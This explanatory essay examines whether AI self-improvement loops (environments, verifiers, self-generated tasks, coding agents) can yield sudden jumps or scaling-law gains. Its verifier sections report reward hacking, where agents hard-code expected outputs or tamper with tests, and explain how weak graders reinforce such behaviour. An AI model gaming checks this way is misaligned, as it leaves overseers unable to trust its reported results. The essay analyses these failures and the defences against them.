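# Can self-improvement loops produce sudden jumps or scaling-law-like gains in AI capability?

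## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system acts, receives a score, and keeps changes that affect its later work. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, does something similar when it fixes a bug. It changes a few lines of the program, runs the tests, checks which ones fail and tries again. It keeps a version that passes more tests than the last one. Some researchers and forecasters expect that once self-improvement loops run reliably, AI capability will rise either in sudden jumps or along a curve as predictable as the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power.

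### The parts of a loop

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new release of its model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The rise from 3 to 52 came from newer models, not from running one model's loop for longer. The figures therefore measure how well a model works in a loop that people set up for it, not how much a loop can improve a model.

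The environment is where the agent acts and sees results, which here means the training code and a machine to run it on. The execution chain is the sequence of edits, runs and checks that takes the agent from the goal to a finished result. The verifier scores that result, here with correctness checks and a clock. The retained change is what remains after the round, which here is the faster code.

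Maturity means something different for each part. A mature environment starts from the same state every time, behaves like the real setting and is easy to copy. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that automatically generated environments may contain invalid states or inconsistent rules, and an agent can learn those faults. An execution chain is mature when the agent can complete it without a person having to restart a crashed run. A verifier is mature when a high score means real success, even as the agent gets better at finding high scores. Without Anthropic's correctness checks, for example, the fastest training program would be one that trains nothing, and an agent that submitted it would be reward hacking, which is raising the measured score without achieving what the score stands for. A retained change is mature when the system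 can find it again, use it, and undo it if it does harm.

Verifiers have long been a weak point in self-improvement loops. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the success of EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on a user who read the output and pruned the rules that went astray. A person is also the verifier in vibe coding, telling an AI what software to build and judging the result by running it. A mature loop runs for many rounds without this kind of human help.

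In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, showed something close to a self-improvement loop. His "autoresearch" gave an agent one file to edit, one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Over two days, Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy thinks agents can work on any metric this way if it is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

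### What exactly improves

After those two days, the small model trained faster, but the agent itself had not changed. Kahn points out that the agent had been adjusting the code of a different, much less sophisticated model, not its own. People often overlook this difference when they discuss self-improvement, and there are three outcomes to distinguish.

The most modest kind of improvement is a better answer to one task. The agent fixes a bug but is no better prepared for the next one. Liu and colleagues classify improvements by what changes. Even if someone keeps the repaired program for years, they don't count the agent as improved unless the work also changed something the agent will reuse.

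A lasting change to the system alters something reusable. This can be the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the harness, which is the code around the model that controls its tools, memory, search and checking. Ren and colleagues, who call the harness a scaffold, describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and harness changes as faster and easier to reverse.

The most ambitious outcome is a system that has become better at improving itself. The improver is the part of the system that proposes changes to the system, and recursive self-improvement is a loop in which the improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. Liu and colleagues write one round of any such process in a form that comes to this:

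Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

Here X is what is being improved, F is the feedback, I is the improver (which in their usage also tests and selects the changes) and k counts the rounds. In most working systems, the improver stays the same from round to round while X gets better. Recursion requires the improver to get better too. A rising score is not enough to show this, because a fixed improver can also raise the score for many rounds.

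A swap test can settle whether a system has become a better improver. Researchers give the same starting system and the same resources to the earlier improver and to the later one, then compare the results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts a gain as recursive if the successor achieves a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources. Liu and colleagues cite one such comparison, on a system called MetaRSI-v1. In the second round, the revised improver gained 7.2 points and the unrevised one 4.9, with the resources used to make the revision counted separately. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. But the gain per round shrank for both improvers, so a system can become a better improver and still slow down. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the wider literature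 that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that reliably accelerating self-improvement remains unproven.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. On that reading, a whole AI company can be the loop, and no single program has to rewrite its own code. Heavier use of AI is not enough by itself, because each cycle's improvements must add to the company's capacity to make the next ones.

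### The shapes a gain can take

The phrase "scaling law" comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. The exponents are small. The exponent for parameters is about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Halving the loss takes about 10,000 times more parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The result was influential because the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so laboratories could use small models to forecast the loss of a large one before training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large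 Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the form L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (word fragments) and E is the loss that remains at any scale because text is never fully predictable. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computing.

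Pretraining itself meets this standard less well than its reputation suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Loss also differs from ability, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls predicting performance on actual tasks a remaining challenge. However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did fit a simple power law to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy for models of up to 17 billion parameters. A scaling law for a self-improvement loop would need the same kind of formula with a different input, such as the number of attempts or the hours of interaction, and would have to forecast later rounds from earlier ones.

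Some invented numbers show how such a curve differs from the other two shapes. Suppose three systems each get 1,000 practice attempts a month and are then tested on 100 held-out tasks, which are not used to choose among changes. The table gives the number of tasks each system fails.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law-like curve | 64 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
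| Sudden jump | 64 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Acceleration | 64 | 63 | 61 | 58 | 54 | 49 | 43 | 36 |

In the top row, every doubling of total attempts cuts failures by a quarter, from 64 after one month to 48 after two, 36 after four and 27 after eight. Anyone with data from the first four months could have forecast the number of failures after the eighth. The monthly gains still shrink, from 16 tasks at the start to about 2 at the end, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

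The middle row falls by two tasks a month, so the forecast for month five is 56, but the actual figure is 30. This is a sudden jump, meaning a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period or input. Afterwards the row falls at the old pace again.

The number of failed tasks in the bottom row falls by one, then two, then three, and so on, so the rate of improvement keeps rising without a jump. This system is the worst of the three, or tied for worst, in all eight months, but it overtakes both of the others in month ten if the patterns hold. Its pattern cannot continue beyond month eleven, because a system cannot fail fewer than zero tasks. A test with a maximum score will eventually stop showing an acceleration, even if the underlying ability keeps accelerating.

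The equal monthly budget matters because if the third system had received more attempts each month, its rising pace might show only that someone was spending more. Real trends usually combine growing budgets with faster progress on a fixed budget. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. That is an acceleration without an obvious jump, but budgets for chips and research were growing too, and we can't separate the causes from this figure alone.

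### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected that once such a machine existed, machines of its kind would design all the later ones. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the key passage.

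That last word is too strong. The deduction shows that the next machine will be better, but not how hard the following design will be or how long it will take. Good also assumes a machine that surpasses people at everything from the start. Today's loops start from narrow skills that are easy to score, so they would have to become broader.

The modern version replaces Good's machine design with learning from interaction. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human-made data is close to its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that any fixed method of generating artificial data soon falls behind the model that learns from it. Data from an agent's own interaction avoids this problem because it improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans, generated a hundred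 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue that rewards should come from consequences in the world, because an agent that learns from an expert's judgment of its plans before they are tried cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems that learned by trial and error mastered Go, chess and StarCraft but did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They propose a reward that combines measurable signals to suit the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" becomes some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. They report no experiment that tests this. They add that physical experience takes time, as in a drug trial, and that this may naturally slow self-improvement.

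### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for large gains from self-improvement loops runs as follows.

1. Feedback from an environment can replace human-made training data as the main source of improvement.
2. Loops can become reliable and cheap enough to run at scale.
3. The system keeps its gains and reuses them in later rounds.
4. Gains in coding help to build the next AI system.
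5. What a system learns in the loop carries over to other kinds of work.

Steady improvement within one field, such as formal proof, needs only the first three premises. For that improvement to follow a scaling law, the return on extra practice must also fit a stable formula. No premise on the list guarantees that it does, so this has to be measured. A sudden jump in the same field needs the first three premises and some reason for progress to come in a short burst rather than evenly.

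Acceleration through AI building AI also requires a strong form of the fourth premise, in which each generation speeds up work on the next by more than the remaining problems get harder. Good's intelligence explosion requires all five premises. Any claim about AI capability in general, rather than just capability at code or proofs, depends on the fifth, whatever shape the gain takes.

What counts as other work determines how demanding the fifth premise is. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) offers a usable rule for robots, under which a task is new only if it requires a new skill or known skills in a new order. Moving the objects around or making the scene harder does not create a new task if the same skills suffice. By an analogous standard, Karpathy's 11% on a somewhat larger model is a useful result but hardly transfer, because the work was still tuning a training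 program.

The fourth and fifth premises are also less separate than they look in the list. Besides writing code, building an AI system requires deciding which experiments are worth running and which results to trust, and these open-ended tasks have no reliable automatic score. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. If loops that train on code and tests don't produce that judgement, people will have to keep supplying it, and the pace of the process will depend partly on them. Anthropic replies that even then, researchers who hand over everything except the direction of the work can each steer far more of it, and that this alone implies compounding acceleration. The first claim seems right, but the second follows only if the extra work makes the next system better at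 taking over still more.

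## How environments, execution chains and feedback work together

A self-improvement loop that trains a coding model repeats four steps. Software picks or generates a task. The agent works on it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm. A verifier scores the result. A training program or the agent itself then saves what worked in a reusable form. Each step costs money and can fail, and a fault in one step can easily look like a fault in another.

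### One round, step by step

A model learning to fix bugs usually trains on tasks from the history of real software projects, where developers have already reported a bug, fixed it and written a test for the fix. The agent receives the code as it stood before the repair. Many of these tasks are useless for training. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one it classes as unsolvable, because the description asked for a check of a full version identifier while the test accepted the first seven characters. In another, the description named the file and the text to change, so the agent had nothing to work out. A model learns little from tasks it always or never solves, and identifying them requires many attempts.

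The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands. This step accounts for much of the computation, since the model has to run again for every action. Faults here can also go unnoticed. KwaiKAT, a Chinese developer of coding models, says in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that training runs for an earlier model often crashed or improved only slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. They then audited a sample of runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox itself. Disks on the host machines had filled to about 95%, so some runs timed out. In the worst cases, one misplaced boundary gave the agent blank output for about 40 steps. After repairs, the share of faulty feedback fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

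The next step is to score the output by running a set of tests. This takes few resources, but the scores are only as reliable as the system that runs the tests. Bugs in KwaiKAT's framework made some verifiers read the wrong settings, which corrupted the results on 6–7% of samples and effectively flipped their rewards.

The last step makes the gain permanent by updating the model's weights, using a batch of scored runs and a training program. This update can go wrong without anyone noticing. In tasks of about 200 turns, KwaiKAT found that the software had split the recorded text into different tokens from the ones the model had produced in roughly 40% of samples. Training on those samples would have adjusted choices the model never made.

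When the improvement is made to a prompt, a memory or the harness instead, someone or something has to decide when to undo it. Ren and colleagues trace one way of deciding to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" from the 1990s, which reversed a system's earlier changes to itself unless a lasting rise in the rate of reward had followed them. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, also notes that a real gain in one part can leave the whole system no better when the bottleneck lies elsewhere or the new part no longer fits the old ones.

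### How coding environments are mass-produced

A coding environment is a snapshot of a project plus everything needed to run it, including the right language version, the libraries and the tests. Builders package it as a Docker image so that any machine can start identical copies. Getting old projects to run is hard because libraries conflict and much of the original setup was never written down.

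The usual check on a finished environment is that its tests fail on the broken code and pass once the builder applies the developer's known fix. If either condition isn't met, the environment can't be used to distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, treats building environments as a skill to train. Its report on the model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which agents set up a repository and learn from the errors. The pipeline shows them past successful builds as examples and intervenes when they keep repeating the same steps. It succeeds at building an environment about 40% of the time, and StepFun has collected 50,000 working environments from more than 15,000 repositories. StepFun also reports that practice at building environments makes the model better at coding, and vice versa. If so, the loop would help to produce its own training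 environments.

The evidence for this comes from StepFun's companion paper, *DockSmith*, in which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed amount of bug-fixing data and varying amounts of environment-building data. With equal amounts of each, scores rose by 2.25 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs, and by 2.09 on its multilingual version. Scores on a test of command-line work rose by up to 3.37 points. With twice as much building data as bug-fixing data, the bug-fixing scores fell slightly. Adding bug-fixing data also raised the success rate at building environments from 34.4% to 35.6%. The two skills do help each other, but a gain of a few points in one round of training is far from showing a self-reinforcing cycle.

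Newer pipelines build environments more reliably. KwaiKAT's pipeline raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% by using ready-made base images, templates for each language and a library of recipes that had worked before. It accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and the results are the same from run to run. It has produced over 100,000 environments. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports working environments for an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories, compared with 23.5 for the general-purpose coding agents Codex and Claude Code. These projects used different repositories, so their success rates don't form a trend.

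A pipeline called RepoFactory goes further and tries to make each environment more useful for training. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes how it asks agents to write a complete program from a description, and gives each candidate environment a score:

Q = A × C × S

A is 1 if the original program passes every test and an empty folder passes none, and 0 otherwise. C measures how far the program's functions depend on one another, and S grows with the number of lines of code and outside libraries. Because the terms multiply, an environment with a broken verifier scores zero however large it is. An agent revises the program, the description and the tests for up to 12 rounds, and RepoFactory restores the previous version whenever a revision does not raise the chosen term.

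An agent could inflate S by padding the code, so the useful evidence is how models perform after training on the results. A 35-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 46.4% on a benchmark of the same kind of task. Without the revision rounds, it reached 41.3%. On four other coding benchmarks, it gained 1.3 to 6.4 points on bug fixing and 6.8 on command-line work. But the model learned by imitating successful runs from Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model that scores 55.9% on the main benchmark. Much of the gain may therefore be skill transferred from a stronger model, which a developer can't repeat once its own model is the strongest available.

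Environments are expensive to build. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 turning about 572,000 proposed code changes into 45,320 environments, or roughly $20 each. They then spent $576,000 having agents attempt the tasks and discarding those that were too easy or impossible. About 9,000 environments remained, so each useful one cost around $160 in total. *Change2Task* (2026) cites a larger collection, SWE-Universe, with 807,693 environments.

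Self-improvement loops are easier to run in software than in robotics, because a program can copy and reset a repository perfectly. A robot can work in only one place at a time, and a person has to reset its workspace when it drops something. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad and validated domain.

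### Models that set their own problems

Some loops avoid much of this cost by having the model produce its own training material. An early example, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), needed only questions and their correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the loop keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Training on both sets of reasoning produces a new model, and the cycle repeats. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review, reports gains comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger.

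STaR also showed that the first round of such a loop works only if the model already beats chance. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not get started even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, so the loop keeps a lot of it. *EpiCaR* (2026) found that models trained this way often become worse at judging how likely they are to be right, a problem that accuracy scores don't show. Modern systems still use hints. KwaiKAT's agents receive hints about what to inspect on tasks they have never solved, which raises their success rate to roughly 20%. The team then has the model produce a version of the run that doesn't depend on the hint.

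STaR still needed people to supply the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that need. One model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to solve a puzzle in which the program, input or output is missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples. Python checks the answer. Before accepting a puzzle, the system confirms that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice.

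To steer the model towards useful puzzles, the system estimates the share of attempts p that succeed and pays the puzzle-setter

reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1.

The reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. This is sensible when Python checks the answers, but it would be dangerous with a less reliable verifier, because a single mistaken pass would give an impossible puzzle the highest reward.

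A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, even though none of the puzzles came from the mathematics tests. Training may have produced part of the mathematics gain by bringing out ability the model already had, since the ordinary instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter base model scores 37.0 on the same tests. Averaged over both subjects, gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On puzzles like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

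Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, split the work between two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. No program checks the answers. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to images, gives the Challenger's reward as

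reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

where p is now the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common one. A question on which half the answers agree earns the full reward of 1. If nine in ten agree, it earns 0.2.

The *R-Zero* paper reports that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds, so the pattern of larger gains for larger models does not hold here.

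According to a later paper, *J-Zero* (2026), R-Zero peaks in its second round and then declines, as does a similar method called G-Zero. J-Zero trains a judge alongside the other two roles, so that the standard of marking rises with the standard of the answers. It kept improving through its tenth round and gained 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on tasks without them. These results don't show whether the gains would continue beyond ten rounds.

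Small technical choices can determine whether such a loop helps. *GameSmith* (2026) had a model play automatically generated games against itself. It compared two ways of estimating how good each result was, using the same games and starting model for both. With one, the model stayed above its starting level and finished 2.3 points higher in mathematics and 4.6 points higher in logical reasoning. With the other, it had fallen below its starting level by step 40 and returned to it only at the end.

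*SE-Bench* (2026) found a different limit when it tested whether models can absorb new knowledge by practising on problems they write themselves. Absolute Zero's method scored 0, while ordinary supervised training on similar self-written problems reached 22.5%, so the problems were usable. Absolute Zero's method probably failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and a model never uses a fact it doesn't know.

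### Verifiers, from proof checkers to human opinion

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ most in how they score answers. The table ranks the main kinds of verifier by how often they pass bad work. Its entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Verifier | Bad work it passes | Delay | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost none, if the formal statement means what people intended | Seconds to minutes | Very low |
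| Unit tests | Anything the tests leave out | Seconds to hours | Low, once the environment exists |
| Model comparing an answer with a known one | Some wrong answers that look equivalent | Seconds | One model call |
| Learned judge with no known answer | Persuasive or familiar-looking errors | Seconds | One or more model calls |
| Human opinion | Errors the person lacks the time or skill to find | Minutes to weeks | High |

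The order would change with the task. For example, an expert who spends a week on a program may find faults that every test misses. A strict verifier can also reject good work. StepFun found that using a model to check answers in science and mathematics beat using a rule-based checker by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps, probably because fixed rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form.

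For tasks with no correct answer, StepFun uses a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates how likely the response is to win. Without safeguards, such judges reward the wrong things, so StepFun penalises length and gives zero to responses with invented citations or overconfident claims. A second model reduces the judge's training reward when the judge picks the better response for a bad reason. Adding this model improved every benchmark score by 0.5% to 3% over 200 training steps.

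Most learned judges imitate human opinion with less human work. KwaiKAT trained one to spot poor working habits, such as finishing a repair without rerunning the relevant tests. An untrained model did not apply the rules strictly, so people labelled past runs and the judge was trained on those labels. Training rewarded it for each real violation it found and penalized it for each false accusation. The judge can now mark any number of runs without further labelling, but it inherits the labellers' oversights.

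### How a 2% error rate can spoil most of the successes

Suppose a verifier passes every good solution and wrongly passes 2% of bad ones. That sounds reliable. But the share of false successes among everything that passes depends on how often the agent produces good solutions. If g is the share of good solutions, it is

false share = 0.02 × (1 − g) / (g + 0.02 × (1 − g)).

Here is what happens over 10,000 attempts.

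| Good solutions | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | False share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but bad solutions become so numerous that 2% of them outnumber the good ones. For the same reason, an accurate medical test can produce mostly false alarms when it screens for a rare disease.

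This matters for self-improvement because a loop is supposed to move towards problems the system can barely solve. The verifier's mistakes have little effect on easy tasks, but they may account for most of the apparent breakthroughs on the hardest tasks, where a new capability would first appear. Retrying doesn't help, because an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts and retries until one passes the verifier will end with a false success about two times in three.

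False passes could also distort the choice of tasks, as Absolute Zero's reward shows. If its verifier had the same 2% error rate, an impossible puzzle would have a 15% chance of at least one false pass in eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15). A puzzle with exactly one false pass would earn 0.875, more than a puzzle the model correctly solves half the time, so the puzzle-setter would learn to write impossible puzzles.

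### How feedback breaks under optimisation

The calculation treats the 2% pass rate for bad solutions as fixed, but training changes it. If two-thirds of the solutions that pass are false, then two-thirds of what the loop reinforces is behavior that fooled the verifier. Suppose that after one round, 4% of the agent's bad solutions pass. In the row with 1% good solutions, the false share of passing solutions rises from 66% to 80%. The measured pass rate also rises, so the agent appears to be improving.

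Reward hacking grows this way even when no agent plans to deceive. KwaiKAT found successful runs in which the agent had hard-coded the expected outputs or tampered with the tests. The agents that build environments can do the same. Fu and colleagues use a separate agent to check that a new test script contains a real test, not just a hard-coded "pass" signal. Without that check, a pipeline could produce thousands of environments that reward any answer.

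A judge taken from the same model has a different weakness, since it tends to share the model's mistakes. R-Zero's majority vote is the clearest case. If the Solver gives one wrong answer six times out of ten and the right answer the other four, the vote labels the wrong answer correct, and training rewards the Solver for repeating it. If the Solver later gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten, measured success has risen from 60% to 90% while real accuracy has fallen from 40% to 10%. To prevent this, J-Zero trains its judge on two kinds of comparison, one with answers weaker than the Solver's usual work and one with answers better than the Solver can produce in a single attempt. Removing the better answers lowered performance by 1.64 points and removing the weaker ones lowered it by 0.97, so a judge seems to benefit most from training on work beyond the current level of the model it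 marks.

Loops can also run out of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways in which self-written problems look more varied than they are. Problems within a batch may differ from each other but repeat the same kinds from earlier batches. Or the wording may change while the reasoning stays the same, as when a maths problem swaps apples for oranges. The model then practises a shrinking set of skills while its scores on its own problems stay high.

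In a 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, Wen cites a systematic study that groups these failures by what the loop allows into its training data and what ties its rewards to reality. If either fails, collapse is the default result. This fits the contrast above, since Absolute Zero ties its rewards to a running program and R-Zero ties them only to the model's agreement with itself. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the two systems also differ in their tasks and training.

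### Hidden tests, separate graders and fresh tasks

Developers can keep the tests out of the agent's reach. RepoFactory's agents never see the original program or the evaluation code, which becomes available only when the verifier runs. KwaiKAT also deletes the project's version history, where an agent could otherwise look up the real fix. It gives full marks only if the repair passes the tests that used to fail without breaking any that already passed. Absolute Zero hides tests on a small scale. When the model has to write a program from examples, it sees only half of them, and Python then checks the program on all of them.

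Hiding tests from an agent becomes less effective the more often the loop uses them. Each score gives the agent a little information about the tests, and over thousands of attempts it can learn to pass a test it has never read. The tests that guide the loop should therefore be different from the held-out tasks that measure its progress.

A separate grader can remove far more errors than it makes. In the row with 1% good solutions, adding a second verifier with its own 2% error rate cuts the 198 false passes to about 4, or 4% of all passes, but only if the two verifiers make unrelated mistakes. If half of the false passes fool both, about 101 remain, and half of all passes are still false. Two judges built from the same model probably share many mistakes, whereas a test suite and a judge that reads how the agent worked should share few. KwaiKAT uses the latter combination, and it removes or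 gives less weight to runs that passed the tests by a shortcut.

Fresh tasks stop an agent from benefiting from what it has memorised about old ones. RepoFactory and Zhang and colleagues both leave out repositories that appear in well-known benchmarks, so that a rising score can't come from having seen the answers. But at Fu and colleagues' prices, 1,000 new and useful coding environments would cost about $160,000, and a loop that runs for many rounds needs a steady supply. Having the model write the tasks is far cheaper, but keeping them varied is then a problem again, and this approach works best where a program can check the answers.

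## What coding practice shows, from vibe coding to autonomous agents

Programs can check work more easily in coding than in almost any other field, and programmers have handed parts of the loop to AI one at a time. In February 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy named one stage of this change "vibe coding", in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He told the AI what he wanted, often by voice, and accepted every change without reading it. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. If it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought the method suited "throwaway weekend projects". The following month, in a reply Willison also quotes, Karpathy added that he rarely worked this way in full and more often still looked at the code.

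Besides verifying the model's work, a vibe coder relays errors to the model by running the code, copying the error message and pasting it into a chat window. Relaying errors takes no judgement, so developers could automate it as soon as models could run commands.

### From pasted snippets to overnight runs

Anthropic says its engineers wrote code by hand until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short snippets and copying the output into their editors. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in the same month as Karpathy's post. By mid-2026, according to the company, its agents were running their own code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

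METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software task that a model can finish half the time. It measures length by the time a person would need. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

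Programmers now leave such agents running overnight. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A short script picks the next item from a list of small tasks and starts an agent, which writes the code and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the script saves the change, marks the item as done and starts a new agent. Each agent begins with an empty memory, because one that carries everything from one task into the next tends to get confused. People still write the list, and each item needs a clear condition for passing, so an item should read "add a navigation bar that highlights the current page" rather than "build the dashboard", which is too vague.

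Running many agents at once is harder. In early attempts, agents that shared one list spent their time waiting for each other and made small, safe changes instead of working on the difficult parts. The team behind Cursor, a code editor, did better with a hierarchy in which planner agents divided the work, worker agents carried it out and a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. Osmani reports that hundreds of agents organised this way produced over a million lines of code for a web browser in a week. Line count doesn't measure how well the browser works, and much of the evidence from AI companies has the same problem.

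### Why coding came first

A coding agent can undo almost anything because programmers keep their projects under version control, which stores every earlier state. A failed attempt therefore wastes only time and computing power. The feedback is also exact, since a failed test gives the agent the expected and actual return values, and often the line where the error occurred.

Much of this machinery already existed. For decades, programmers had written tests for one another to catch changes in one place that broke something elsewhere. They had also left a large public record of problems and solutions. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025.

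Robotics lacks most of these advantages. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes how a robot trained on human demonstrations can make a small error, end up in a position that no demonstration covered, and then make a larger error. The DAgger method corrects this by having experts label the right action for the positions the robot reached, so every round needs more expert work. A coding agent in an unfamiliar state gets much of the same help from an error message, which takes almost no effort to produce.

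Even in coding, the loop depends on how carefully people prepared the project. Osmani cites Willison's observation that agents imitate the tests they find, so a project with clean tests tends to get more clean tests. Presumably agents imitate careless tests too, which makes the test suite a worse verifier as the code grows.

### The gains that Anthropic reports

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the share was over 90%, according to a company filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Some of the later increase may come from a change in what the company counted. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, and the September figure refers to "contributions" to the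 code.

The amount of code grew too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. These figures suggest that people write an even smaller share of the code than the percentages imply. If total output was eight times the old level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining fifth was still 1.6 times the engineer's entire old output. Engineers who had mostly stopped typing code can't have written that much by hand. Anthropic says that the code it cannot attribute to Claude includes automatically generated files, and that its method misses some of Claude's work.

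The multiple rose from 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to 8. At the average growth rate of those two steps, it would have reached about 14 by the third quarter, so 45 looks like a sudden jump. However, the 8 and the 45 may not be comparable. The earlier figure is merged code divided among everyone who had contributed any in the past year, while the filing gives code contributed per engineer. Even if the jump is real, it is in the volume of code, which can rise sharply without any new capability if a company runs more agents.

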